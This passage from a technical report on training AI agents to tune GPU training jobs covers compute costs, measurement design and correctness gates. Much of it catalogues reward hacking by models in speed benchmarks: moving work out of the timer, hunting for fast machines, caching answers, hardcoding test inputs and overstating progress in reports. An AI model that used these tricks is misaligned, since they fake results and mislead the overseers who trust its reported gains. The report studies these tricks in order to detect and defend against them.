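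A more recent system applies the idea to the layouts of very large models. Yin, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Shard*, trained a small neural network to choose the degrees of tensor, expert and pipeline parallelism, the batch size, and the dimension along which to split each operation. The jobs ran finished models and did not train them. A simulator estimated the throughput, and the reward was

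$$r = \alpha\,x + \beta\,(x - b)$$

where *x* is the simulated throughput per chip, *b* the best throughput so far, and α and β are positive constants. A layout that beats the record gets a bonus, and an invalid layout gets a large penalty.

The network searched about a billion possible layouts on up to 24,000 GPUs using 4,000 simulated measurements, which took less than ten minutes. Its layouts had up to 3.5 times the throughput of those from simulated annealing, a standard search method, but at most 1.06 times that of the best layout that followed Megatron-LM's usual rules for splitting operations.

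The 6% gain was simulated. Yin and colleagues had checked the simulator against Megatron-LM's standard layouts, but the gain came from an unusual one. The network learned about one workload at a time and could not read code, diagnose a crash or explain its choice, so this experiment is closer to an efficient search than to training an engineering agent.

The closest case with a language model is *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026). It trained Qwen3.5-4B to get NanoGPT, a popular script for training a small language model, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. The agent proposed changes, and a larger model wrote the code. In one example, the agent proposed a faster optimizer kernel and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training.

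This reward measures more than throughput, because time to a target loss depends on both the speed of each step and the number of steps. The agent can therefore also raise its reward by changing how the model learns. Tian and Yang compared two ways of rewarding time, and the version that penalized the agent for the time it used did better. Both agents were trained with reinforcement learning, so the result does not show how much either gained from it. Communication between servers was also a large part of the problem on GLM-4.5, and a job on eight GPUs does not involve any.

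A limited review of the literature found no published experiment in which a language-model agent learned from the throughput of a multi-node training job. The available evidence comes from experiments that ran searches on whole jobs and experiments that trained agents on smaller tasks.

### The cost of a training run

One baseline run of the MiniMax-M2 job used 17.58 GPU-hours, or about 16.5 minutes on 64 GPUs. At the baseline's speed, the run's 14 steps take about 8.6 minutes, so nearly half the time was presumably spent starting the job and loading the model.

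Dai and colleagues used 153,600 attempts to train CUDA Agent, if each item in a batch was one attempt. The table shows how much GPU time it would take to train an agent with that many attempts on jobs like this one, using different measurements. The figures for an eight-GPU job come from the budget for ATTUNE's ablation experiments, about 45 GPU-hours for 20 runs.

| Measurements in each attempt | GPU-hours per attempt | GPU-hours in total |
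|---|---|---|
| One timing of the MiniMax-M2 job | 17.58 | 2.7 million |
| A full ATTUNE campaign on the MiniMax-M2 job | 203 | 31 million |
| One timing of an eight-GPU job | 2.25 | 350,000 |
| Twenty timings of an eight-GPU job | 45 | 6.9 million |

Pretraining Beam took about 3.2 million GPU-hours in total. Training the tuner would take almost as many with one timing per attempt, and nearly ten times as many with a full campaign per attempt. This comparison doesn't account for differences between types of GPU.

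The assumptions behind this estimate could make it too high or too low. The agent might need fewer attempts than CUDA Agent because current models already tune jobs well, or more because jobs vary more than kernels do. Crashed runs use less GPU time than complete ones. One timing per attempt is probably too few, since CUDA Agent could test and time its kernels many times before submitting one. The totals also leave out the computing needed to run the agent and update its weights. In ATTUNE, using the language model cost about $58 per MiniMax-M2 campaign, while 203 GPU-hours at $2 each would cost about $400.

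The time would be manageable with one timing per attempt. A cluster of 6,144 GPUs could run 96 copies of the MiniMax-M2 job at once and finish 2.7 million GPU-hours of measurements in about 18 days. Full campaigns would take about seven months on the same cluster.

Whether this is worth the money depends on how much the trained agent improves on a search with an untrained one. Suppose its recipes were 5% faster than ATTUNE's. Each would save about 4.8% of a job's GPU-hours, so the laboratory would recover 2.7 million GPU-hours after running jobs that would otherwise take about 57 million. Roughly 6,500 GPUs would take a year to do that much work. With full campaigns, the laboratory would need a year's work from about 75,000 GPUs to break even. The cheaper version could make sense for a large laboratory, but only if the 5% advantage is real and lasts long enough as models and hardware change.

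### Cheaper ways to measure

The simplest way to reduce GPU-hours is to use fewer attempts. Cutting the batch from 1,024 attempts to 64 would reduce 2.7 million GPU-hours to about 170,000, but each update would be based on less evidence and the agent would train on fewer kinds of jobs.

Smaller jobs save almost as much without reducing the number of attempts. In the ablation experiments, full ATTUNE typically found its first 20% gain after 3.9 GPU-hours on GLM-4.7-Flash and 5.2 on Nemotron-3-Nano. Five GPU-hours per attempt would give the agent time for a short investigation, and 153,600 attempts would then take about 770,000 GPU-hours, about a quarter of Beam's pretraining. However, a one-server job gives the agent no practice with communication between servers.

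A third option is to predict each recipe's speed and measure only the most promising ones. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on single kernels. A language model read the code of a reference kernel and a new one, and assigned probabilities to eight ranges of speedup. The search proposed four times as many kernels as usual and measured only the quarter that the model ranked highest, so it used the same GPU time as a search without predictions.

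The search with predictions found a faster kernel than the ordinary search on three of six tasks and tied on one. The ordinary search did better on the other two, by about 5% and 7%, although it had already come close to its best result after a few measurements.

Khan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to improve the predictor. When they rewarded it only for naming the correct range, it became confident about some badly wrong predictions, and its rankings got slightly worse. Adding a reward for accurate probabilities reduced the overconfidence and improved the rankings. A tuner needs accurate probabilities to decide when to run a real measurement.

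If a predictor worked as well for whole jobs, measuring a quarter of the attempts would cut the 2.7 million GPU-hours to about 680,000. But the predictor would first need training data. Khan and colleagues released 12,388 measured kernels, which took 600 GPU-hours to produce. The same number of MiniMax-M2 timings would take about 218,000 GPU-hours. Every tuning campaign produces some of this data anyway, but a predictor trained on one framework may be inaccurate for another.

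Simulators avoid even this cost, as Learning to Shard shows. But simulators and predictors can both overestimate a recipe's speed, so a lab would still need regular measurements on real hardware.

### The bias toward quick attempts

Slow measurements also affect what an agent learns. Many reinforcement-learning systems update the model as soon as some attempts finish, because waiting for the slowest would leave hardware idle. In a fixed period, a strategy that takes a short time produces more finished attempts than an equally popular strategy that takes longer. Yang and colleagues show that the total push toward a strategy is then proportional to

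$$\frac{p\,A}{\Delta t}$$

where *p* is the probability that the agent chooses the strategy, *A* its average advantage and Δ*t* the time it takes.

On one of the Kaggle problems, the agent settled on a simple statistical model that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64. It stopped using slower methods, even though they scored 0.65.

An agent that tunes training jobs would see much larger differences in how long its attempts take. Suppose it submits a recipe after one 20-minute test, with an advantage of 0.1, as often as it investigates for three hours, with an advantage of 0.3. The quick strategy produces nine times as many attempts and gets three times the total reinforcement, although the thorough one gives better recipes. Multiplying each update by the attempt's duration, as Yang and colleagues do, cancels Δ*t* and gives the thorough strategy three times the reinforcement of the quick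 one.

Time still matters to a laboratory, though, so Tian and Yang subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of time a script uses. At first, a script that crashed on its first line scored better than a genuine attempt because it used almost no time. They fixed this by treating every failed script as if it had used the maximum time and subtracting a further fixed penalty.

Tuning has a natural price for time, because both the benefit and the cost are in GPU-hours. If a job would take *H* GPU-hours on the baseline recipe, the agent makes it *s* times as fast, and its measurements use *c* GPU-hours, the laboratory saves

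$$H\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right) - c$$

A 5% speedup saves about 4,800 GPU-hours on a job that would take 100,000, which is more than 250 tests of the MiniMax-M2 kind would use. On a 300 GPU-hour job it saves 14, less than a single test would use. This reward would therefore encourage an agent to keep investigating long jobs and leave short ones alone.

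## How agents raise the measured speed without making training faster

A reward for saved GPU-hours works only if the measured speedup is real. Agents have found many ways to produce false speedups by changing what the clock covers, which machine runs the job, or how much of the work gets done. Most of the known cases involve single kernels, but the most detailed one involves a complete training job that takes about two seconds.

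### The CIFAR-10 experiment

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Programmers compete to train a network on it to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU. In July 2026, researchers gave this task to Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model had five runs of 100 million tokens each, with tools for writing and running code but no internet access. An automatic scorer timed each submission.

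Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds, so the researchers had them start from an older program that takes 2.59 seconds. The models cut its measured time by 22.9% and 23.4%, but mostly by shortening the training schedule, which the researchers had padded so that the starting code would reliably reach 94%.

Fable beat the record by training the network on smaller images first. It shrank the images from 32×32 pixels to 24×24, moved to 28×28 after a few passes through the data, and finished at full size. A 24×24 image has 56% as many pixels as a full-size one, so the early steps take much less compute. Small images also carry less information, and the network needed a slightly longer schedule to reach 94%, but the total time still fell.

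This technique, progressive resizing, is common in speed contests on ImageNet, a larger image collection, but no public CIFAR-10 record had used it. Fable found some form of it in four of its five runs. The other two models considered it but never tried it. Opus 4.8 wrongly believed that a known solution already included it.

Progressive resizing was a real advance on this task, where any method that reaches 94% is allowed. An agent that tunes training recipes would not be allowed to use it, because it changes the training inputs.

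During the runs, the scorer measured a 22.0% improvement for Fable. After removing the changes they considered illegitimate, the researchers measured 7.6%. The difference overstates the gaming because the two figures come from different timing setups. The scorer timed the record program at about 2.16 seconds and measured each submission only 4 to 16 times. For the 7.6% figure, the researchers ran the best solution 200 times on a setup that matched the published records. The 22.0% is also probably an average over all five runs, including one that switched to two GPUs and finished at 1.14 seconds.

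The researchers also estimated what Fable's best solution would have scored on the final setup if some of its tricks had been allowed. The gains in the table are relative to the record program's time of 1.978 seconds.

| How the solution was timed | Time | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation included, averaged over many machines | 1.828 s | 7.6% |
| Preparation left out | 1.766 s | 10.7% |
| Preparation left out, faster machines selected | 1.726 s | 12.7% |

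On this setup, the tricks account for about two-fifths of the apparent gain.

The largest false gain came from doing work before the clock started. The network trains on randomly altered copies of the photographs, which the record program made while the clock ran. Fable made the copies for every pass during an untimed setup phase.

Fable also looked for faster machines. A cloud service assigned each submission to a machine, and some machines were faster than others. The scorer pooled the timings of identical files, so resubmitting the same file would only have added another timing to its average. In one run, Fable submitted copies that differed by a few bytes so that each would get its own average. In another, it spent about 60 rounds looking for a fast machine.

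The third trick was to let the GPU cool down. Fable noticed that the first of four timed trials was about 0.02 seconds faster than the others, and suspected that the GPU slowed down as it heated up. Fable added an untimed 60-second pause before each trial, which cut the measured time by about 0.009 seconds.

Fable listed the advance preparation among its main techniques, apparently as a fair one. By contrast, it called the altered copies "risk-free lottery tickets on node speed" and used the word "genuine" only for improvements to the algorithm or the kernels. It apparently distinguished faster training from the effects of cooling and machine selection, but it did not treat exploiting those effects as cheating. Its reports were also unreliable. In one, it claimed progress from a 12-second baseline, although that run had started at about 2.17 seconds, and took credit for techniques already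 in the starting code.

Many of the tricks appeared after Fable had run out of better ideas. In its best run, it declared the work complete after using half its tokens. After an automatic message prompted it to keep improving, it came up with the cooling pause. The 60-round search for a fast machine and the switch to two GPUs also began right after such messages. Letting an agent stop early might prevent some gaming, although the tricks would still increase a reward that depends only on speed.

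### Work outside the timed region

Agents that write kernels also hide work from the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel problems, reports that the benchmark's checks rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The table shows the four most common reasons.

| What the agent did | Rejected submissions | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated in a less precise number format | 259 | Stricter limits on numerical error |
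| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | Checking that these functions are unchanged |
| Ran work on an untimed stream | 100 | Banning additional streams |
| Returned a saved answer | 67 | New inputs at new memory addresses |

A stream is a queue of work for the GPU. A timer that follows one stream can miss work on another, so the kernel seems to finish early. In a more elaborate case, an agent recorded a sequence of GPU operations for later replay, but the recording left out the main calculation. The first run did the calculation and passed the correctness check, while the timed replays did almost no work.

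The obvious defense is to run the timer in a separate program that the agent cannot change, and to stop the clock only after all the GPU's work has finished. Banning additional streams is simpler, but a training job needs several streams to overlap communication with computation, which is one of the main legitimate ways to make it faster.

Timing a whole training job from outside makes work harder to hide. If the timer runs across many consecutive steps and stops only when every GPU has finished, an agent can hide work only before the first timed step or after the last. ATTUNE times only the last ten steps of a 14-step test, so an agent that could edit the training code might move work into the first four steps or postpone it until after the test.

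The CIFAR-10 researchers closed their loophole by counting preparation time as part of each solution's measured time. This is fair when the timed run is the whole job, but a recipe test covers only a tiny part of the job. Ten minutes of compilation would dominate a five-minute test, yet it adds only 0.006 seconds per step to a job of 100,000 steps. Many benchmarks therefore leave setup out. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, excludes compilation and input construction from the timed region.

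One way to separate one-time setup from work that every step needs is to time the complete program at two lengths. If it takes *T*₁ seconds for *n*₁ steps and *T*₂ seconds for *n*₂ steps, the cost per step is

$$t = \frac{T_2 - T_1}{n_2 - n_1}$$

Compilation cancels out because both runs include it once, but preparing the data for every step in advance does not, because the longer run has more data to prepare. The method requires longer tests and misses anything that happens at intervals longer than the test, such as saving the model every thousand steps.

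### Faster machines

An agent can benefit from a faster machine by chance, as in Anthropic's training-speed test, but Fable deliberately searched for fast machines.

The usual defense is to keep the hardware conditions constant. SOL-ExecBench runs one test at a time on each GPU and locks the GPU's clock speed, which also prevents an agent from gaining speed by letting the chip cool down. But a locked clock hides the slowdown that may occur in normal use when a GPU reaches its power limit, so a recipe that draws more power could lose its advantage outside the test.

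A better comparison alternates the baseline and the new recipe on the same machines, after they have reached their normal operating temperature. A scorer can then repeat the test on machines the agent did not choose. Fable's altered copies would lose their advantage in the repeat test, because a copy that happened to run on a fast machine would probably run on an ordinary one the next time.

Choosing machines is sometimes part of an engineer's work. One slow server can hold up all the others in a synchronous training job, so finding and removing it does make training faster. The evaluator therefore has to decide which machines the agent may choose from, and give the baseline the same choice.

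### Skipped work

The largest false speedups come from code that does not do the work at all. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a team of agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to write kernels for NVIDIA's B200 GPU, including one meant to run a whole mixture-of-experts layer. Early versions of that kernel sometimes appeared to be more than 1,000 times as fast as the PyTorch original.

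The test program reused the same input locations in memory on every repetition. The agents added a cache that saved the output of the first repetition and returned it whenever the same locations were used again, so later repetitions gave the correct answer almost immediately. In a real model, the inputs change every time, so the cache would be useless.

Luo and colleagues responded by adding rules to every agent's instructions that banned this kind of caching and required any agent using a legitimate cache to report its speed both with and without saved results. The final kernel was 92.68 times as fast as the PyTorch code. In an official contest evaluation, it was 1.71 times as fast as the kernel from FlashInfer, an established library, which shows that the agents could also achieve legitimate speedups.

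The size of a speedup does not show whether it is real. Another kernel in the same project ended up 1,101 times as fast as PyTorch, apparently for a legitimate reason. It selects the 2,048 most relevant tokens from a text. If the text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, all of them qualify, so the kernel skips the scoring. This shortcut gives the right answer for any text that short, and 69 of the 128 test cases used only texts that short.

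METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, from February 2025, describes similar problems in KernelBench, which led the group to remove 45 of the 250 tasks before using the rest. In some tasks, the output hardly changed when the input did, so a kernel could pass by returning a saved answer. In others, the output always stayed between −0.01 and 0.01, and the test accepted errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros could pass.

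METR also discarded 17 solutions that used additional streams, because it could not time them reliably. Another solution was suspiciously fast. It requested a block of memory without filling it, and apparently received the block that still held the reference program's correct answer.

The same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which it said made kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that the system had avoided the correctness check by exploiting a memory fault in the evaluation code. Sakana confirmed the fault in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company later introduced a more demanding benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification,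 and Optimization*.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an audit that tested seven models on KernelBench, found a more deliberate trick. One task applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the dimensions used in the test, and ran a proper kernel otherwise. The measured speedup was 374x.

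Testing with other dimensions would not have caught this. Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions but multiplied the values by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and a kernel had to pass all three tests as well as the original one. They also switched on TF32, a faster and slightly less precise mode for multiplying matrices, in the PyTorch baseline. With the extra tests and the faster baseline, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch.

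On the benchmark's multi-operation tasks, most of this drop came from the fairer baseline. Turning on TF32 in the baseline cut the average speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the new inputs then lowered it only to 0.85x. On single operations, where skipping work is easiest, the new inputs alone cut it from 1.37x to 1.17x. An agent can therefore show a large false speedup without any trick if the baseline leaves out a common setting.

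New inputs are effective against saved answers, but how they vary matters. Zhang and colleagues warn that models could anticipate their three fixed changes, or adapt to the changes after learning which tests they fail. Random changes would be harder to anticipate but would still miss shortcuts that fail only on rare inputs.

An agent could also skip communication between GPUs in a multi-GPU job. D2K-Bench inspects this traffic to confirm that the required exchange took place. A recipe reward would need a similar check, because a training job that stops combining gradients could run faster without crashing.

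### Testing in real use and human audits

Timing a kernel inside the program that will use it catches problems that isolated tests miss. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on kernels from 11 complete models. In isolated tests, four of the agents achieved average speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x. When the researchers put the kernels into the models, only 22 of 110 combinations ran correctly without changes. After they removed the faulty kernels, the best agent's average speedup was 1.25x.

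Most of these failures were ordinary incompatibilities, such as kernels that crashed on input sizes the separate test did not include. But a reward based on the separate tests would have reinforced them along with any deliberate tricks. Claude Code would also have earned at least as much reward as KDA, a system that adds planning and review to the same model, because it did at least as well on the separate tests, even though KDA scored three times as high in complete models.

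Measuring whole-job throughput provides this defense automatically, because it tests the code in the actual training job. A kernel that slows down communication lowers the score, and each training step brings new data and slightly different weights, so a saved output soon becomes wrong. However, each measurement takes much more compute.

Human review is still the last defense. SOL-ExecBench requires it before a submission can become the new baseline, because new exploits still appear. The CIFAR-10 researchers also had to inspect and retime Fable's solutions before they could state its real gain. Human review is practical for the final result of a search, but not for 150,000 training attempts.

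Language models can help check kernels for hacks. In KernelBench-Verified, two models examined the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the stricter tests. Both models flagged six of them, and a manual review found that four of the six, less than 1% of all the kernels examined, were real hacks. The true share could be higher, because this count leaves out any hack that only one model flagged or that both missed.

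### Gaming during search and during training

In all the cases so far, the agents' weights stayed fixed, so a false result did not make the model more likely to cheat on the next job. People could discard the result and fix the test. Reinforcement learning would reward every undetected trick, making the agent more likely to use it again.

Tehrani and colleagues saw several tricks while training GPT-5 to write kernels. Some solutions called the original PyTorch operation. Others added a kernel that left the result unchanged, or ran a kernel and ignored its output. One variant contained an optimized version that could never run. These tricks avoid the work of writing a useful kernel. Most do not make the program faster, but they can still score well under a reward that gives substantial credit for correctness.

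Even uncommon tricks would appear in many training groups. If agents cheated as often as in SOL-ExecBench, and their attempts were independent, the chance that a group of eight contained at least one such attempt would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.145)^8 \approx 71\%$$

If the checks caught nine out of ten, about 11% of groups would still contain a successful trick.

The score for a detected trick also matters. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.10 for a 10% gain, and a trick earns 1.50 if it goes unnoticed. If a check catches a share *d* of tricks and gives them zero, the average reward for cheating is 1.5(1 − *d*). Cheating pays unless the check catches more than 93% of tricks. If a detected trick instead costs one point, its average reward is

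$$1.5\,(1-d) - d$$

Then cheating no longer earns more expected reward than honest work once the check catches 56% of cheating attempts. A penalty makes an imperfect check much more useful, as long as the check rarely punishes honest work. The kernel that skipped scoring for short texts shows how easily an unusual but valid shortcut could look like cheating.

This calculation treats all tricks alike, but training affects them differently. If a check always catches saved answers and never catches advance preparation, training will discourage saving answers and reinforce advance preparation. The number of detected tricks would then fall while the amount of cheating stayed the same or grew. Dr. Kernel's check has this limit, since it detects kernels that never run but not every way of avoiding work. A laboratory would need a second set of checks that does not affect the reward, as well as an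 audit of a random sample of successful attempts.

The training environment should also record why an attempt scored badly. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a system for training models to write kernels. The system separates cheating from compilation failures, crashes and wrong answers, which lets developers see whether a particular trick is becoming more common.

Instructions to agents are a weaker safeguard than checks. Luo and colleagues relied on rules in the agents' prompts, and call them necessary. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) also uses such rules, but enforces them by inspecting the code before compilation and keeping the reference answers out of the kernel's reach. If a rule existed only in the prompt, reinforcement learning would reward agents for breaking it.

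### Whether developers can close the loopholes

The list of loopholes may be limited. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collected 15 KernelBench exploits from public reports, 11 of which attack the timing or the correctness check. The same few ideas recur in different projects, including saved outputs, hidden streams and answers left in memory, so developers can write a defense once and reuse it. *CANN Bench* (2026), for example, includes such defenses in its specification. It gives credit for speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the chip.

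The hardening project goes further by having one agent attack a benchmark and another repair it. But it counts an attack on KernelBench as successful only if the reported speedup exceeds 12x. On a well-tuned training job, a trick that raises the measured speed by just 5% could matter as much as a real improvement, and Fable's cooling pause raised it by only about 0.5%.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, the strongest model gamed the scorer most often and most inventively. All three models tried to change what the scorer measured, so using a weaker model would not have avoided the problem. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Fable started from the record program, where honest gains were hard to find, while the other two also worked from a program with a padded schedule. Five runs per model are also too few to rank the models reliably.

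*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, 2026) found the opposite pattern in ordinary programming. The researchers gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly all models passed the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. They treat the gap between visible and hidden results as a measure of reward hacking. Some of the gap came from deliberate tricks, such as a 2,900-line program that had memorized the test inputs, but some came from features that did not work together. Weaker models may therefore have larger gaps because they are worse programmers. A stronger model could make fewer such mistakes and still be better at finding a flaw in a timer.

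The software around a model also affects how often it cheats. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code that controls another, without changing the second agent's model. They kept a rewrite only if it improved results on data that the second agent could not see. On separate kernel tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for a human-designed agent, even though they did not select any rewrite for reducing cheating. Hidden evaluations may have helped by favoring agents whose gains lasted beyond the visible score, but the experiment did not test this explanation separately.

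The number of remaining loopholes depends partly on what the agent is allowed to change. ATTUNE edits only settings, so it cannot change the timer, add a cache or move code out of the timed region. A laboratory could probably secure such an environment well enough to train an agent in it. An agent allowed to rewrite the framework's code could find larger real gains, but it would also have many more ways to produce false ones. It is safer to start training with settings alone, then allow code changes in the parts of the framework where the checks have held up against deliberate attacks.

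## Whether a faster recipe still trains the same model

Even if no agent can manipulate the timing, speed cannot be the whole reward. A training job can run faster by skipping part of the computation or doing it less precisely, and it usually still finishes without an error. An agent can cause this unintentionally by turning on an option that seems to affect only speed.

### Two settings that change what a model learns

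Fan and colleagues give two examples from tuning Amazon's recipes. The first is the expert capacity factor, a speed option for mixture-of-experts models. The router in these models sends more tokens to some experts than to others, and the GPUs holding the busiest experts delay the others. A capacity factor limits how many tokens each expert processes. If eight experts share 8,000 tokens and each can process at most 1,000, an expert that is sent 1,500 drops 500 of them. The limit shortens the training step, but the expert isn't trained on the dropped tokens.

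The second example is a flag called `--grad-reduce-in-bf16`, which looks like a communication setting but also changes how each GPU adds up gradients. It makes GPUs exchange gradients in 16-bit BF16 instead of 32-bit FP32, which halves the traffic. Each GPU also sums the gradients from many microbatches before it updates the weights, and with this flag it does so in BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Just above 1, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a running total of 1 leaves it at 1 however often the GPU repeats the addition, whereas in FP32 the total would grow.

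Neither setting makes a job crash, so both would get past the earlier tuners that check only whether a job runs.

### ATTUNE's correctness gate

ATTUNE's gate has two checks, both outside the agent's control. Before a launch, a program compares the new recipe's settings with the baseline's, using the values the framework will actually apply, because one flag can silently change others. It then looks up each difference in a registry the agent cannot edit.

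The gate rejects settings that the registry lists as changing the training. The list has 182 arguments, which affect things like the data, batch, optimizer, loss and number format. The registry also lists combinations that trigger known software defects. Changes to how the job divides work between GPUs normally pass. A kernel that computes the same function differently passes if it has done well in a separate comparison with an FP32 version. Settings that the registry doesn't cover also pass this first check, but the gate flags them for human review.

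After the run, the gate compares the two recipes' losses at the first training step. Both recipes start from the same weights and read the same batch, so their losses should differ only because of rounding. The gate rejects a recipe if the difference exceeds 5%.

Fan and colleagues tested the gate on runs they already knew to be legitimate or faulty. It passed all 460 legitimate runs. The settings check rejected all 29 faulty configurations, and the loss check rejected all five runs with code faults in the forward pass. But the gate wrongly passed all nine runs with code faults that affect the weight update. The table shows some of the faults.

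| Fault | Change in first-step loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert capacity factor of 1 | +7.6% | Refused before launch |
| Gradients combined in BF16 | −0.04% | Refused before launch |
| Learning rate multiplied by 10 | −0.02% | Refused before launch |
| Labels shifted by one token | +190% to +872% | Rejected after the run |
| Some gradients not combined across GPUs | 0.00% | Missed |
| Load-balancing loss set to zero | 0.00% | Missed |
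| Some gradients summed instead of averaged | 0.00% | Missed |
| Loss mask shifted by one token | +2.0% | Missed |

The loss check alone would have caught the capacity factor but not the gradient flag, because the flag changes the first loss less than many legitimate settings do. The gate can catch that flag only through the registry.

The perfect score on configurations is less impressive than it looks because the registry already listed these faults. Nineteen of the 29 were uneven pipeline splits, which loaded the wrong layers' weights into parts of the model. ATTUNE's agent had tried these splits in the ablation experiments before anyone added them to the registry. In one campaign, the fastest run used such a split, so rewarding speed alone would have given the highest score to a broken job.

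The loss check would have caught the splits anyway, since they at least tripled the first loss. But it would have missed a defect that appeared on GLM-4.5 with 32 pipeline stages. That layout halved the load-balancing loss, an extra term that discourages the router from overusing a few experts, and left the main loss unchanged. The registry could stop this defect only after someone had discovered it.

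### Why the first loss misses faulty updates

The order of operations within a step explains most of the missed faults. With *w*₀ for the starting weights and *B*₀ for the first batch, the job first computes the loss and then updates the weights:

$$L_0 = L(w_0, B_0), \qquad w_1 = w_0 - \eta\,u(g_0)$$

Here *g*₀ is the gradient, *u* is the optimizer's rule for turning it into an update, and η is the learning rate. A mistake in *g*₀ or *u* changes *w*₁ but not the first loss, *L*₀, which would be the same even if the job never updated its weights.

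Five of the nine missed runs, each on a different model, failed to combine one group of gradients across GPUs. Skipping this step reduces communication, so it could make a job faster, and a speed reward would then favor it. Shifting the loss mask, which selects the tokens that count toward the loss, did change the first loss, by 2.0%. But legitimate changes moved it by up to 1.98%, which leaves almost no room for a threshold between the two.

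Checking a few more steps barely helps. Training usually starts with a very low learning rate, so a single faulty update hardly affects the next loss. Eight of the nine faults changed the second step's loss by at most 0.05%. From the third step on, ordinary differences between runs interfere with the comparison. On GLM-4.7-Flash, losses from runs of the same recipe differed by as much as 16.5% at the fourth step. Fan and colleagues also tried checking the size of the gradient at the first step, but legitimate changes moved it by between −68% and +907%.

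They argue that these code faults matter less for ATTUNE, which changes only settings. But a legitimate setting can activate faulty code. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another Amazon system, which tests whether training software works correctly. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs, some of its normalization weights received eight times the correct gradient, because the software summed a gradient it had already combined. ATTUNE's gate treats a change in tensor parallelism as safe unless the registry lists a defect, and this fault would not have affected the first loss.

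Another fault came from storing the weights in BF16 to save memory. With a learning rate of 0.000005, the optimizer typically changes a weight by about that much per step. But for weights near 0.02, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding cancels the change. In the test, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old value, while the loss looked normal. ATTUNE's registry should reject this option because it changes the number format.

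Wen and colleagues tested three frameworks and five models in September and October 2026 and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning the job raised no error and its loss kept falling. A registry of known defects will always lag behind new models and software.

A laboratory could make the gate stricter by refusing every setting the registry does not list as safe. Amazon's public leaderboard of tuned recipes has this rule. The agent would lose some legitimate gains, but nobody would have to review unknown settings by hand.

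### A stricter loss comparison rejects correct recipes

The gate also runs a convergence check from NVIDIA's Megatron-Bridge software, which compares the loss curves of two runs. Fan and colleagues treat its result only as advice. They ran the baseline recipe for GLM-4.7-Flash 27 times and compared every run with every other in both directions, for a total of 702 comparisons. The check failed 151 of them (21.5%), even though every run used the same recipe. The model's loss spikes during the first ten steps, and differently in each run.

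The check passed all 132 legitimate runs on six other models. But on a job like GLM-4.7-Flash, it would often penalize correct work. If each correct recipe had an independent 21.5% chance of failing, about 86% of groups of eight correct recipes would contain at least one wrongly rejected recipe. Loosening the check would avoid this but let more faults through.

### Comparing tensors

A more sensitive check compares the numbers inside the computation. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for one training step. It runs a small version of the model on a single GPU as the reference, then runs the same model with the parallel layout under test, using the same starting weights and data. It collects the intermediate results, gradients and updated weights from all the GPUs, assembles them and compares them with the reference. This covers the weight update, which ATTUNE's loss check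 misses.

The two sets of numbers will differ slightly even without a fault, because splitting a sum between GPUs changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. To find out how much difference to allow, the tool runs the reference again with tiny random changes to its inputs. Rounding differences stayed near the precision limit of BF16, while the two faults that Jiang and colleagues plotted produced errors about 100 times as large.

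The tool found all 11 known silent faults in the test, plus three new ones in NVIDIA's training software. Several involved settings that a recipe tuner would want to change. One produced wrong gradients when communication overlapped with computation, and two affected recomputation. For one fault, the comparison took 54 seconds, while the loss differed by 3% only after 4,000 steps, which took 6 hours and 40 minutes.

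If each check takes 54 seconds on eight GPUs, checking 153,600 attempts would take about 18,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the 2.7 million needed to time the MiniMax-M2 job once per attempt. Layouts that need more GPUs would take more GPU-hours to check, but this kind of test still looks practical for every attempt that beats the baseline.

Passing the comparison is evidence that the faster recipe trains the same model, but it doesn't prove it, as *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) notes about testing methods in general. One step uses only one batch, and some faults appear only with unusual data or in a full-size model. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about a thousand GPUs in which a faulty kernel occasionally corrupted a few rows of a gradient, but only with rare patterns of tokens. An alert appeared after more than 3,000 steps, and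 experts then spent five days looking for the cause without finding it. When the faulty run first diverged from a correct one, their losses differed by only 0.00001.

ByteDance checks changes such as new recomputation settings with a tool that looks for the first point at which two runs stop matching bit for bit. This comparison needs no tolerance, but engineers must first control every harmless source of variation, and a recipe that legitimately changes the order of additions could still fail.

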